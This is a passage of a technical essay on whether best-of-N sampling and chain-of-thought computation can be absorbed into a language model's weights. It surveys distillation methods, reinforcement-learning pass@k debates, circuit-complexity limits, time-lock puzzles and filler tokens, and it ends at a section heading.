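with natural logarithms. To see where this comes from, suppose that a model has so many possible answers that none is likely by itself, and let u be the fraction of draws that an answer beats. Best-of-N sampling multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by N × uᴺ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor is log N + (N − 1) log u, and the average of log u among winners is −1/N.

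For 16 draws the bound is 1.84, and for a thousand it is only 5.9. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) points out that the true divergence is slightly lower for a language model, because its outputs are discrete rather than continuous. With a pass/fail scorer it can be much lower. In the example with a 10% success rate, it is 1.42.

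The winner of N draws beats a fresh draw from the original model N times out of N + 1, because each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. With 16 draws, that is 94% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that no other distribution with the same divergence from the original model can raise this win rate by as much as one percentage point. Because the divergence is small, the training target is close to the original model, where training starts. A divergence of 1.84 averages less than 0.004 per token over a 500-token answer, although the changes may be concentrated in a few tokens where the model chooses an approach. This closeness doesn't guarantee that a network can represent the target.

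### Training on winners and losers

The simplest way to absorb best-of-N sampling is to draw N answers to each training question, keep the best one, and fine-tune the model on the answers kept. With unlimited data and a network able to represent the best-of-N distribution, this reproduces that distribution. Gui and colleagues tried it on Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model with 2.8 billion weights, and found only a marginal improvement over the model they started from. The method uses data inefficiently because it discards every answer except the best.

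Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the n answers. It compares how much more likely the model finds the best answer than the worst one, as a difference between log-probabilities. Under the best-of-n distribution, this difference should exceed the original model's by an average of

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is about 18.1 for n = 8. The number of draws fixes the target, so nobody has to choose how hard to push the model. But a model can reach the target by making both answers less likely, as long as it lowers the worse one further. The probability it removes has to go somewhere, and in practice much of it went to very long answers. BoNBoN therefore adds the plain fine-tuning on winners as a second term, which keeps the winners likely.

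Gui and colleagues tested this on short dialogues and summaries of online posts, using an existing reward model (a network trained to score answers by human preference) to judge the answers. In dialogue, a single answer from the BoNBoN model trained with eight draws beat the original model's about 85% of the time. True best-of-8 sampling should win 88.9% of the time, so training absorbed most of the gain. DPO and IPO, two standard methods of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, won about as often only with settings that nearly doubled the average answer length.

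In BOND, Sessa and colleagues instead train the model to match the best-of-N distribution by minimising a weighted sum of the divergences in each direction between the two distributions. Minimising the divergence in one direction amounts to fine-tuning on winners, which makes the model cover the full range of winning answers but can spread its probability too widely. Minimising it in the other direction makes the model concentrate on answers that are likely to win, though it can end up producing the same few repeatedly.

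The second direction is a form of reinforcement learning in which an answer's reward is essentially log a, where a is the chance that an answer drawn from the original model is no better. The best answer receives 0, a middling one −0.69, and one at the bottom 1% −4.6, so the reward penalises bad answers more than it favours outstanding ones. It also depends only on how answers rank, which Sessa and colleagues suspect makes flaws in the scorer harder to exploit. To estimate a, they drew 16 answers from the original model and counted how many were no better. In a summarisation task with N = 8, weighting the two directions equally reduced both divergences. Fine-tuning on winners alone produced answers that ranked noticeably lower.

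### Reaching a large N in small steps

Taking the best of four answers, each of which is already the best of four, is the same as taking the best of 16. A developer can therefore train a model to imitate best-of-2 sampling, use the trained model as the new starting point, and repeat. After ten perfect rounds, the model would match best-of-1,024 sampling from the original, although no round drew more than two candidates per question. Sessa and colleagues found that reward kept rising when they trained this way. When they trained with a fixed N, reward levelled off, and it did so sooner for smaller N.

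Their practical version, J-BOND, draws one answer from the model in training and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of the model's earlier weights. Two draws are too few to estimate a rank, so J-BOND uses a crude reward of −log 16 if the new answer is worse than both anchor answers and 0 otherwise. For a median answer, this reward averages to the correct value, log ½, because both anchor answers are better a quarter of the time and a quarter of −log 16 is −log 2, or log ½. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND gained more reward for a given divergence from the original model than ordinary reinforcement learning did with any of four penalties on that divergence. Google DeepMind also used J-BOND to fine-tune several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

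Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, prove that such repetition converges to an equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to beat each other's answers. The model ends up with all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, unless some of the original model is mixed in at each round, which keeps the endpoint closer to the original. Their method uses the win rate itself instead of its logarithm, which is hard to estimate from samples. They report results at least as good as J-BOND's, with less sampling and training.

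This endpoint is attractive only as far as the reward model is reliable. Sessa and colleagues warn that when N is too large, best-of-N sampling exploits the reward model's errors. A model that has absorbed the search also absorbs those errors.

### A model as its own scorer

Huang and colleagues score each answer with the original model itself, using the log-probability it assigns to the whole sequence, including the reasoning steps. This self-reward adds no outside information, so any gain must come from making better use of what the model already contains.

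Greedy decoding, which always writes the most likely next token, can miss a model's most likely answer. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time, and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer of probability 6%, although the answer that starts with B has probability 40%. Best-of-N sampling by likelihood would select the B answer if it appeared among the samples. If training then raised that answer's probability above one half, greedy decoding would find it too, because each of its tokens would be more likely than all the alternatives combined.

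Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if, on nearly every question, it gives the original model's most likely answer with high probability. Their method SFT-Sharpening draws N answers to each of n questions, selects the likeliest and fine-tunes on the selection. Theorem 4.1 bounds the share of questions on which the trained model gives the most likely answer with probability 1 − δ or less. Up to a constant factor, that share is at most

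log(|Π|/ρ)/(δn) + C/N*

Here |Π| is the number of models training can choose from, ρ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and N* is N divided by log(2/δ). More questions reduce the first term, and more draws per question reduce the second.

The number C measures coverage, or how much probability the original model gives to the answers that selection would pick. It equals 1 divided by that probability, averaged over questions. A model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 10% on every question has C = 10. If the probability is 50% on half the questions and 0.1% on the other half, C is 501, because the low-probability half dominates the average.

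Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some classes of models, any method that learns only by drawing answers and reading their probabilities needs a number of draws proportional to C, apart from logarithmic factors. SFT-Sharpening is therefore about as good as such a method can be. If the method draws more answers only where the model is uncertain, halving the share of failures takes about twice as many draws instead of four times as many. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can avoid the dependence on C altogether, but the proof requires the class of models to have a favourable structure.

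Huang and colleagues used N = 50 to train two small models on sets of problems where sampling had already shown promise. They compared the accuracy of single random draws from each trained model with that of greedy answers from its original version.

| Model | Task | Gain in accuracy, relative to greedy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH (competition problems) | 19.2% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logical deduction) | 12.5% |
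| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8K (school word problems) | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% |

The gains are averages over three runs, each measured at its best point during training, and the last gain varied by 5.6 points either way. After training, Phi3.5-Mini did not fully match its earlier performance with 50 samples per question. The experiments show that training can absorb part of the benefit of best-of-N sampling, and Huang and colleagues describe them the same way.

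### The chain stays in the answer

The trained models in these experiments still write a chain of thought, because the winning answers they learned from contained written steps. Suppose each answer takes 500 tokens. Best-of-16 sampling then needs 8,000 forward passes, but the 16 answers can be generated in parallel, so only 500 passes have to run in sequence, followed by the scoring. The trained model generates a single answer, which saves 7,500 passes but still takes 500 in sequence.

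Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct became less accurate on GSM8K as N grew when they selected the likeliest of N answers. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so the likeliest answers tend to be short. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to selection favouring answers with less reasoning. This isn't a test of absorption, because nobody trained the model to answer briefly, but drawing more short answers did not make up for the missing steps.

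### When the weights cannot represent the winners

Theorem 4.1 assumes realizability, meaning that one of the models available in training has exactly the best-of-N distribution. Huang and colleagues give an example in their appendix where no available model comes close to that distribution.

The answers in the example are two tokens long, with a vocabulary of, say, 1,000 tokens. The models represent tokens by fixed features, and tokens 1 and 2 have the same features in first position, so every model in the class must start with each of them equally often. The original model starts with each about half the time. After token 2 it nearly always produces token 1, while after token 1 it picks any of the 1,000 tokens with equal probability. The answer "2, 1" therefore has a probability of almost 50%, and every other answer has at most about 0.05%. Best-of-10 sampling by likelihood returns "2,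 1" 99.9% of the time, but no setting of the weights can raise its probability above 50%, because token 1 is always as likely as token 2 to come first.

These are two-step models with simple linear scores, not transformers. A transformer learns its own features and could easily tell the two tokens apart. The example still points to a difficulty that transformers share. A trained model must choose its first token before it has written the rest of the answer, whereas best-of-N sampling chooses between finished answers.

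That commitment can require serial computation. Suppose a model must begin its answer with "odd" or "even", then square a given number a million times modulo a 300-digit number, writing out each remainder. A scorer accepts the answer if the first word describes the last remainder. A model that guesses the first word and does the squaring correctly is right half the time, so best-of-10 sampling succeeds 99.9% of the time. A model trained to imitate the accepted answers would have to write the correct word before writing out any remainders. If repeated squaring is as serial as complexity theorists conjecture, no fixed number of layers can do this once there are enough squarings.

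In such a case, the circuit bounds of Li and colleagues also rule out absorbing best-of-N sampling. A developer could easily avoid the problem by letting the model give its verdict after the squaring, but the chain would then do what the ten draws did before. The remark that best-of-N sampling raises different questions of representation therefore holds when the model can tell from the question and the text so far which continuation is likely to win, but not when finding out takes a long computation that the model has yet to write down.

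Parallel computation can also be too large to absorb. Huang and colleagues prove that finding the most likely answer can be NP-hard, even for a model that is easy to sample from. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most theorists believe none exists. In their construction, the model first assigns each point of a network to one of two groups by a fair coin toss. The more links run between the groups, the more likely the next token is to be a 1, so the most likely complete answer describes the division with the most links between groups. Finding that division is a classic NP-hard problem known as maximum cut.

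Best-of-N sampling solves this problem if N is large enough, and all the draws can run at once. But with 100 points, any particular division has a probability below 10⁻³⁰, so N would have to be around 10³⁰. The proof stores the network of links in the model's weights. If the question supplied the links instead, a polynomial-size transformer that always found the best division would place all of NP inside P/poly, which most theorists think is false. Giving the transformer a chain of thought of polynomial length would not help, since it could still solve only problems in P/poly. So a computation that can run in parallel may still require too much work for a network to absorb.

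### Why rare answers need so many draws

In practice, Theorem 4.1 excludes the maximum-cut problem because the coverage number C would be astronomically large. The same limit applies to ordinary questions, though less severely. If a model gives the desired answers a combined probability of p, then drawing log(1/ρ)/p samples is enough to include at least one of them with probability 1 − ρ. A 99% chance of success takes 47 draws if p is one in ten, about 4,600 if p is one in a thousand, and about 4.6 million if p is one in a million. A much smaller N would not be enough, because best-of-N sampling raises the probability of an answer at most N-fold.

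Long solutions can easily be this rare. If a solution depends on 20 choices and the model makes each one correctly half the time, independently of the others, the whole solution appears about once in a million draws. Absorbing the search into the weights moves this sampling into training but doesn't remove it. A developer who needs 4.6 million draws for each of 10,000 training questions has to generate 46 billion answers. Drawing only two candidates per round would require fewer answers per round, but the right solution would hardly ever be among them in the early rounds, so the model would have to improve on such questions by generalising from easier ones.

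Huang and colleagues found that, with 50 draws, most of their combinations of model and task produced a correct answer at least once for most questions. But in most cases, the benefit of selecting by likelihood levelled off after 10 or 20 draws. More draws help only while the scorer can still rank better ones above worse ones.

### Does reinforcement learning only turn pass@k into pass@1?

The reinforcement learning behind current reasoning models resembles repeated best-of-N training in which a program scores each attempt by checking its final answer. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is the success rate of best-of-k sampling with a perfect scorer. If training only made the model's best attempts more frequent, pass@1 would rise towards the original model's pass@k, but the trained model would only solve problems that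 the original could also solve with enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that this is roughly what happens. In tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt or a few, but with a large number of attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models more efficient at finding solutions already within their reach, and had even put some solutions out of reach. They found that distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could extend what a model could solve.

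The original model can overtake the trained one when both get enough attempts. Suppose the original has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on each attempt, and the trained model always solves 80 of them and never the other 20. The trained model scores 80% however many attempts it gets. The original scores 10% on average with one attempt, 79.4% with 15 and 81.5% with 16. Absorbing best-of-N sampling exactly could not cause such a loss. A model that had absorbed best-of-16 sampling perfectly would have an 81.5% chance on every problem, and four attempts would bring it to 99.9%. If reinforcement learning reduces pass@k for large k, it doesn't just absorb the search but also discards approaches that would have succeeded on some problems.

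Two replies from 2025 dispute the broader conclusion. *ProRL*, by researchers at Nvidia, attributes it partly to training that was too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt they sampled. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* objects to the measure, since a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. On recent AIME problems, when the researchers counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct,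 the trained model kept its advantage at every k they tested.

*ProRL* offers the more direct evidence that training can go beyond the original model's reach, but failure in a finite number of attempts cannot show that a solution had zero probability. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance will usually be missing from a thousand samples. Both sides agree that training greatly improves a model's success rate on a single attempt. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning absorbs more than a search through the original model's answers could find. The trained models in these comparisons still write out their reasoning.

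### Training a model that will keep its N draws

Chow and colleagues instead assume that users will keep drawing N answers, and argue that a model should therefore learn to produce a good set of attempts rather than the best single one. Suppose that only one of two methods will solve a problem, and the model can determine only that the first has a 60% chance of being right. With one attempt, always using the first method is best and succeeds 60% of the time, but more attempts with the same method add nothing. Picking a method at random for each attempt succeeds only 50% of the time with one attempt, but 75% with two and 97% with five. Training a model for a single answer does not reward this variety, and losing it would make repeated sampling less effective.

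Chow and colleagues train the model to maximize the success rate of the answer selected from N attempts. With a perfect pass/fail scorer, that rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for a problem that the model solves with probability p. For N = 16, raising p from 10% to 11% increases the success rate by about three percentage points, while raising p from 50% to 51% adds almost nothing, because 16 attempts already succeed nearly every time. Training therefore focuses on hard problems. Chow and colleagues report that the trained models mixed their best answers with more varied ones that might suit a particular problem better.

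On the MATH collection, this training raised Gemma 2B's accuracy with best-of-32 sampling from 26.8% to 30.8%, and its pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, from 60.0% to 67.0%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, pass@16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1%. The gap between 26.8% and 60.0% on MATH before this training shows how much best-of-32 accuracy depends on the verifier, which often failed to select a correct answer when the model had produced one.

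## Which problems cannot be done in fewer steps

Training can remove a chain of thought only if the network's layers can reach the answer in fewer dependent steps than the chain takes. Combining 32 shuffles one after another takes 31 steps, but a parallel method needs only five. Nobody knows a shortcut for a million squarings modulo a suitable 300-digit number. Both problems are called "serial computation", so the claim that serial computation cannot be absorbed into a model's weights may be true of the squarings but false of the shuffles.

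### Thirty-two shuffles in five rounds

In Li and colleagues' card problem, a model with a chain applies one instruction at a time and writes down the resulting row. A parallel method instead combines the instructions with each other. Following (1 2 4 3 5) and then (5 4 3 2 1) has the same effect as the single instruction (5 3 4 2 1), whatever order the cards are in. In the earlier example, the first instruction produced the row 2 3 1 4 5. The combined instruction turns that row directly into 5 1 4 3 2, the same result as before.

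Because the combination doesn't depend on the starting row, nobody has to wait for that row. Sixteen people can combine 32 instructions in pairs, eight people can combine the 16 results, and so on until one instruction is left. The total work is still 31 combinations (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1), but it takes only five rounds, and a million instructions take 20 rounds.

Therefore, if TC0 differs from NC1, no network with a fixed number of layers can solve the S5 problem at every length, but a network whose number of layers grows with log n can. Each extra round of pairwise combination doubles the length a network can handle. If a round took two layers, for illustration, an 80-layer network could combine 2⁴⁰ shuffles, or about a trillion, far more than fit into any current model's input. If a deep network without a chain fails at S5 at the lengths that occur in practice, the cause is more likely to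 be that training did not find the pairwise method than that the network has too few layers.

Pairing works for any process with a small, fixed number of states, since a block of steps amounts to a list of where each state leads. A similar method finds routes in a network of one-way roads. With 1,000 towns, a parallel machine first marks which pairs of towns are joined by a single road, then which are joined by a route of up to two roads, then up to four. After ten doublings, it has covered every possible route. The method needs little depth but a lot of width, because each round considers a million pairs of towns.

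### Circuit evaluation and P-completeness

The pairing method becomes impractical when the state is large. If each step of a computation passes 100 bits to the next, combining two steps without knowing the first one's input means describing the result for all 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰. Shuffles avoid this problem because an instruction moves the cards in the same way regardless of their order, so five numbers describe its effect on all 120 rows. Some computations with large states also have short descriptions of this kind, but nobody knows how to find one for every computation.

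In the circuit value problem, which Li and colleagues tested their networks on, the task is to compute the output of a described circuit. The problem is P-complete, which means that it is in P and that very shallow circuits can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give one for every problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. "Fast" here means using circuits of polynomial size whose depth is at most some power of log n, and the class of problems with such circuits is called NC. Most theorists believe, but have not proved, that NC is smaller than P, because decades of work on parallel algorithms have produced shortcuts for particular problems but no general one.

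Even if P-complete problems can't be efficiently parallelized, a circuit doesn't have to be evaluated one level at a time. A developer who knows the circuit in advance can always save a constant factor. If each gate has at most two inputs, a gate four levels up depends on at most 16 values from the starting level, so a table with 65,536 rows can replace those four levels. This reduces 1,000 levels to 250. Replacing six levels at a time would take tables with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows, so table size soon limits the saving.

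P-completeness also describes the problem as a whole, which includes many easy cases. A circuit with 1,000 gates may be only ten levels deep, and then ten rounds are enough to evaluate it. A network that fails on deep circuits may still correctly evaluate most of the circuits it is given.

### Repeated squaring and time-lock puzzles

The shortcut for repeated squaring depends on the modulus. Squaring a number t times raises it to the power 2ᵗ. If the modulus is a prime p, powers repeat with a period that divides p − 1, so the result depends only on the remainder of 2ᵗ after division by p − 1.

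Squaring 3 a million times modulo 101 gives 3 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Because 101 is prime, this exponent can be replaced by its remainder after division by 100, which is 76 and takes about 20 squarings and a few doublings to find. Six squarings of 3 then give 3⁶⁴, and multiplying this by the intermediate results 3⁸ and 3⁴ gives 3⁷⁶, which is 71 modulo 101. The whole calculation takes fewer than 40 operations instead of a million. With a 300-digit prime, the final power would take about 1,000 squarings, since the exponent can have about 1,000 binary digits. The work is still serial as far as anyone knows, but its length depends on the size of the modulus and hardly at all on the number of squarings requested.

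If the modulus n is the product of two primes p and q, the same method works with (p − 1)(q − 1) in place of p − 1. But someone who knows only n has to find that number first, which is as hard as factoring n. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, used this difference to design a way of sending messages to the future. The sender encrypts a message with a random key, chooses p, q and a starting number a, and sets the number of squarings, t, that a computer should need to recover the key. Because she knows p and q, she can use the shortcut to compute a to the power 2ᵗ. She adds the result to the key, publishes the sum with n, a and t, and erases the primes. Anyone else has to do the t squarings to recover the key.

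Rivest and colleagues wanted a puzzle that extra computers would not help to solve faster. A long search for a key would not work, because a thousand computers can search a thousand times as fast. They chose repeated squaring, which they say "seems to be" intrinsically sequential. They know of no obvious way to parallelise it to any large degree, apart from a little parallel work within each squaring. Cryptographers still rely on that conjecture. It is stronger than P-completeness, because it rules out any substantial saving in the number of squarings, while P-completeness only makes very large savings unlikely.

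### A definition that makes room for training

The circuit bounds don't apply to a network that makes occasional mistakes, and the time-lock puzzle was not designed to account for advance preparation. Verifiable delay functions, a later idea from cryptography, address both gaps. Such a function takes a set number of sequential steps to compute, but anyone can check its output quickly. A public lottery could use one with an hour's delay to derive its winning number from closing share prices. A trader who shifts a price at the last moment then cannot find out in time whether the change would help him.

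An opponent might prepare for days before the prices arrive, so the security definition has to allow for that. Mahmoody, Smith and Wu (2020), in *Can Verifiable Delay Functions be Based on Random Oracles?*, divide the opponent into a preprocessing algorithm and an online algorithm. Each part has a close counterpart in a language model.

| In the definition | In a language model |
|---|---|
| The public parameters, such as the modulus | The task |
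| A preprocessing algorithm that sees only the parameters | Training |
| The state that it passes on | The weights |
| A random input that arrives afterwards | A new question |
| An online algorithm with many processors but little time | The forward pass that gives the answer |

The function takes T sequential steps, and it is σ-sequential, for some σ smaller than T, if no such pair of algorithms can find the output within σ parallel steps, except with negligible probability. Both algorithms may do any polynomial amount of work in total. This is the closest formal statement of "cannot be amortized" that cryptography offers. It rules out even rare success on random inputs, so it also rules out a network that answers nearly all questions correctly within that many steps. It is weaker than Li and colleagues' bounds in one respect, because theirs hold however long the search for the weights takes.

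The strength of the guarantee depends on σ. If σ is close to T, an opponent can skip almost none of the steps. If σ is the tenth root of T, one of the examples Mahmoody and colleagues give, the guarantee for a computation of ten billion steps is only that an opponent needs more than ten.

It is again only a conjecture that any function meets the definition. Squaring modulo n would fail to meet it if the preprocessing algorithm could factor n. The algorithm could then store (p − 1)(q − 1), a single number of about 300 digits, and every later question with that modulus would take about 1,000 squarings instead of a million. A developer who chose the primes could put this number into the weights directly. What training can absorb therefore depends on what the developer knows as well as on the task.

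Another candidate is repeatedly applying a hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed but unpredictable way. If the function were truly random and everybody had to look up its outputs, we could prove without any conjecture that nobody can skip a step, because each output is unpredictable until its input is known. But adding a quick way to check the final answer can make a shortcut possible. Mahmoody and colleagues prove that if the check never accepts a wrong answer, someone can find the right one in roughly as many rounds of lookups as the check takes. Delay functions based on number theory avoid this result because they don't rely on hashing alone.

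### Trading layers for a larger table

Like a shallow circuit, a plain feed-forward network with two layers can compute any function of a fixed number of bits if nothing limits its size. The first layer has one unit for every possible input. For the input 1, 0, 1, for example, the unit

relu(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

outputs 1 on exactly that input and 0 on the other seven. The second layer adds up the units for inputs whose answer is 1. The network is a lookup table, and it doesn't matter how many steps the function would take to compute by other means.

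A table for 20 bits has about a million rows, which a modest network could hold. A table for 50 bits has about 10¹⁵ rows, a thousand times the number of weights in a trillion-weight model. Some designs fall between a single large table and a step-by-step method by looking up several steps at once. For 32 shuffles, the options compare as follows.

| Shuffles combined in one lookup | Rounds for 32 shuffles | Rows in the table |
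|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 14,400 |
| 4 | 3 | 207 million |
| 8 | 2 | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 32 | 1 | 3.4 × 10⁶⁶ |

Cutting the rounds from five to three keeps the network to a feasible size, but cutting them to two does not. Real networks need not store their knowledge in lookup tables, and a cleverer method may take far less space. Still, the table shows why "cannot be amortized" makes sense only with a stated size limit. The defensible claim is that for some problems, every known way of removing the serial steps makes the network impossibly large.

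### Proved minimum lengths for chains

Researchers have also studied how many tokens a chain must contain. Some of their results do not rely on unproved conjectures, but they hold only for simplified models of a transformer.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer needs a chain of thought with length at least proportional to N to compute the parity of N bits, if each attention head looks only at the single position with the highest score. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and heads, but it allows a different network for every input length and places no limits on width, position encodings or feed-forward functions.

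The proof fixes some of the input bits, chosen so that every attention head attends to them. Each number in the network then depends on only a few of the remaining free bits, however long the string is. The same is true of each token the model writes, so fixing a few more bits per token determines the entire chain. If the chain were much shorter than the string, this would determine the answer while leaving most bits free. That is impossible for parity, because changing any free bit changes the answer. It is possible for AND, because a single 0 determines the answer, and one attention head can find that 0 without a chain.

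Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, limit the flow of information instead. In their model, called a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), the text can be cut at any point, and the later part receives only limited information from the earlier part. It receives a summary with a fixed number of bits, written without knowledge of the later part, and a fixed number of individual tokens that the later part selects. Computation on either side of the cut is unlimited. The chain's vocabulary may be larger than the question's by only a constant factor, because otherwise a single token could carry a count of any size.

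The lower bounds hold because the model can form only a limited number of different summaries of an input's beginning. If there are more possible beginnings than summaries, two beginnings must share one. Tomlinson and colleagues construct two such beginnings that also draw attention to the same tokens, then add an ending that makes the correct answers differ. The model has the same information in both cases at every step of the chain, so it gets one of them wrong.

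| Problem | Model of the transformer | Proved minimum | Best known chain | In TC0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | Hard attention | N | N | Yes |
| Middle bit of a product of two N-digit binary numbers | Hard attention | N | N log N | Yes |
| Median of N numbers | Hard attention | N | N | Yes |
| Whether most of n bits are 1 | BAPO | n | n log n | Yes |
| Whether any two of n numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of m | BAPO | n | n | Yes |
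| Route through n towns with e one-way roads | BAPO | e | n² | No, if TC0 differs from NC1 |

The entries give growth rates and omit constant factors, so they don't rule out shortening a chain by a constant factor. In the hard-attention experiments, for example, a network could still solve parity when it wrote only every third running parity.

These lengths are a poor measure of how serial a problem is. Five of the six problems are in TC0, and a single majority gate solves the fourth. Their chains have to be long because a simplified transformer takes in too little of the question at each step. In *pointer chasing*, by contrast, each step depends on the last. The question lists where each of n positions points, and the model has to start at position 1 and follow k pointers. A chain of k tokens is enough, which can be far shorter than the question.

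The two models also give different results for parity. In the BAPO model, parity needs no chain, because one bit is enough to pass on whether the earlier part had an odd number of ones. So the linear bound for parity comes from hard attention. Ordinary attention can average over many positions, and in Deng and colleagues' experiments GPT-2 Small learned nine-digit multiplication without a chain. Amiri and colleagues expect the architecture to limit attempts to shorten chains by training. Their theorems would support this for real transformers only if the hard-attention model captures what those transformers can learn. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a different model allows shorter chains that are practical to learn.

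BAPO lower bounds are also limited, to at most n + 1 tokens for any yes-or-no problem. The model allows unlimited computation on each side of the cut, so it can solve any such problem, even one that no computer can solve, with a chain that copies out the question in n + 1 tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues rule out this shortcut for their best known chains by requiring that the model could also have computed the summaries under the same limits. They don't know whether any problem then needs a chain that grows faster than the question.

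Some problems provably need longer chains. One forward pass takes roughly n² operations, so a problem that takes far more time than that on any computer needs many passes. Theorists have proved that, for every polynomial time bound, some problems need about that much time. For natural problems in P, however, they have almost never proved that more than linear time is necessary, so this argument rarely applies to problems people want to solve.

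### Placing an everyday task

A long chain of thought is weak evidence that a task is serial. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested transformers trained from scratch on the written steps of a path-finding algorithm and found that the length of their output was only loosely related to the problem's difficulty. Tomlinson and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used reasoning tokens roughly in proportion to the size of the question on their three tasks. Two of those tasks are in TC0, so token use can grow with size even when a task isn't serial. The model also wrote more than it needed to. On route-finding and the search for matching numbers, it was still nearly perfect at the largest size tested when limited to 200 words.

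*On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) separates three reasons for a chain's length. Some tokens are needed for computation that exceeds the network's depth. Others are needed for choices that must be made in order, as when placing one lesson in a timetable restricts where the next can go. The rest are overhead, such as summaries, backtracking and repeated derivations, which a different architecture could reduce. The chain must be at least as long as the larger of the first two requirements, but counting tokens does not separate either requirement from overhead.

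A better way to start estimating a task's serial work is to take a correct solution and mark which earlier lines each line uses. The longest chain of dependent lines is an upper limit on the serial steps the task requires, because a parallel machine could follow the same solution in that many rounds. For the GSM8K problem about Josh's house, the longest chain has three steps. Another method may have a shorter chain, as one does for the shuffles.

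Translating a known hard problem into a task can provide evidence for a higher grade. A story in which five people repeatedly swap seats can represent any sequence of shuffles of five items, so tracking who sits where is as hard as composing permutations in S5. A spreadsheet whose cells contain AND, OR and NOT formulas can reproduce any Boolean circuit, so evaluating spreadsheets in general is P-complete. This result applies to spreadsheets with long chains of dependent cells. A household budget with four levels of subtotals doesn't need many serial steps, even if it has many cells.

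Researchers can test such a classification by training networks to answer without a chain, varying the number of layers and the number of dependent steps separately. If each added group of layers doubles the length of the longest problem the networks can solve, the task probably has a pairwise shortcut. If each group adds only a fixed number of steps, the networks have not found one. If a few layers solve every length tested, the chain was making the task easier to learn or to read. Success at a given length proves that absorption is possible at that length, but failure may come from the training method, as it did when distillation failed on five-digit multiplication.

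*Ceiling of a Task* offers a test that does not depend on how the model was trained. It proves limits on how accurately a transformer can do certain tasks without the content of its chain. If a chain takes a model past such a limit, serial work must have produced that chain. No shallow computation could produce even a rough copy of it, and longer questions require longer sequences of dependent tokens. When open-weight reasoning models received the test problem in ordinary words, a chain of fixed maximum length helped them less as the problem grew.

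These tests need tasks that researchers can make longer at will. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks have no measure of problem size, so studies of shorter reasoning report the percentage of tokens saved. A 30% saving on a fixed set of competition problems is compatible with every grade from TC0 to repeated squaring.

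## Whether steps that are not written down count as absorbed

A model can stop writing its steps and still perform them. The LoRi models of Solgi and colleagues run five hidden steps in sequence before they answer. Other models receive a row of meaningless tokens in place of a chain of thought. Neither kind produces reasoning that a person could read. Only the LoRi models do more serial work than a single pass allows, because they return the result of each step to the bottom layer before the next step begins.

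### Filler tokens as gates in a circuit

Filler tokens, also called pause or padding tokens, are contentless tokens, such as dots, placed between the question and the answer. Like the dots in Wei and colleagues' experiment, they give the layers more positions to work on but don't feed any results back to the bottom layer. Suppose again that one layer can do one squaring modulo 101 at each position. A one-layer network that reads 3 and then a thousand dots can compute 9 a thousand times, but it can't compute 81, because that requires squaring the 9 in a second step.

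In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) prove that filler tokens let a transformer with a fixed number of layers compute more functions. In their construction, each filler token stands for a gate or a wire of a Boolean circuit. One transformer layer copies values to the wires, and the next combines them at the gates, so each level of the circuit takes two layers. An 80-layer network could therefore evaluate a circuit of 40 levels, provided there are enough tokens to represent its gates and wires. Li and colleagues' construction for chains of thought needs only two layers for a circuit of any depth.

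With a fixed number of bits per number and an embedding size proportional to log n, transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC0, but without filler they can solve only some of them. With logarithmic precision, transformers with filler can solve exactly the problems in TC0, although nobody has proved that they fall short of TC0 without it. London and Kanade also show that filler cannot replace layers. At fixed precision, for any number of layers, transformers with some larger number of layers can solve problems that the shallower ones cannot, even with polynomially many filler tokens. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture.

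They also trained two-layer networks to compute the parity of up to 300 bits. Without filler, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits, while networks with one filler token per bit did much better. But the networks had to learn from intermediate labels as well as answers, and these labels differed. The labels for the filler tokens were the results of counting tests (are there at least j ones?) that can all run in parallel, while the networks without filler learned from running parities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding filler tokens.

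### Teaching a model to use the dots

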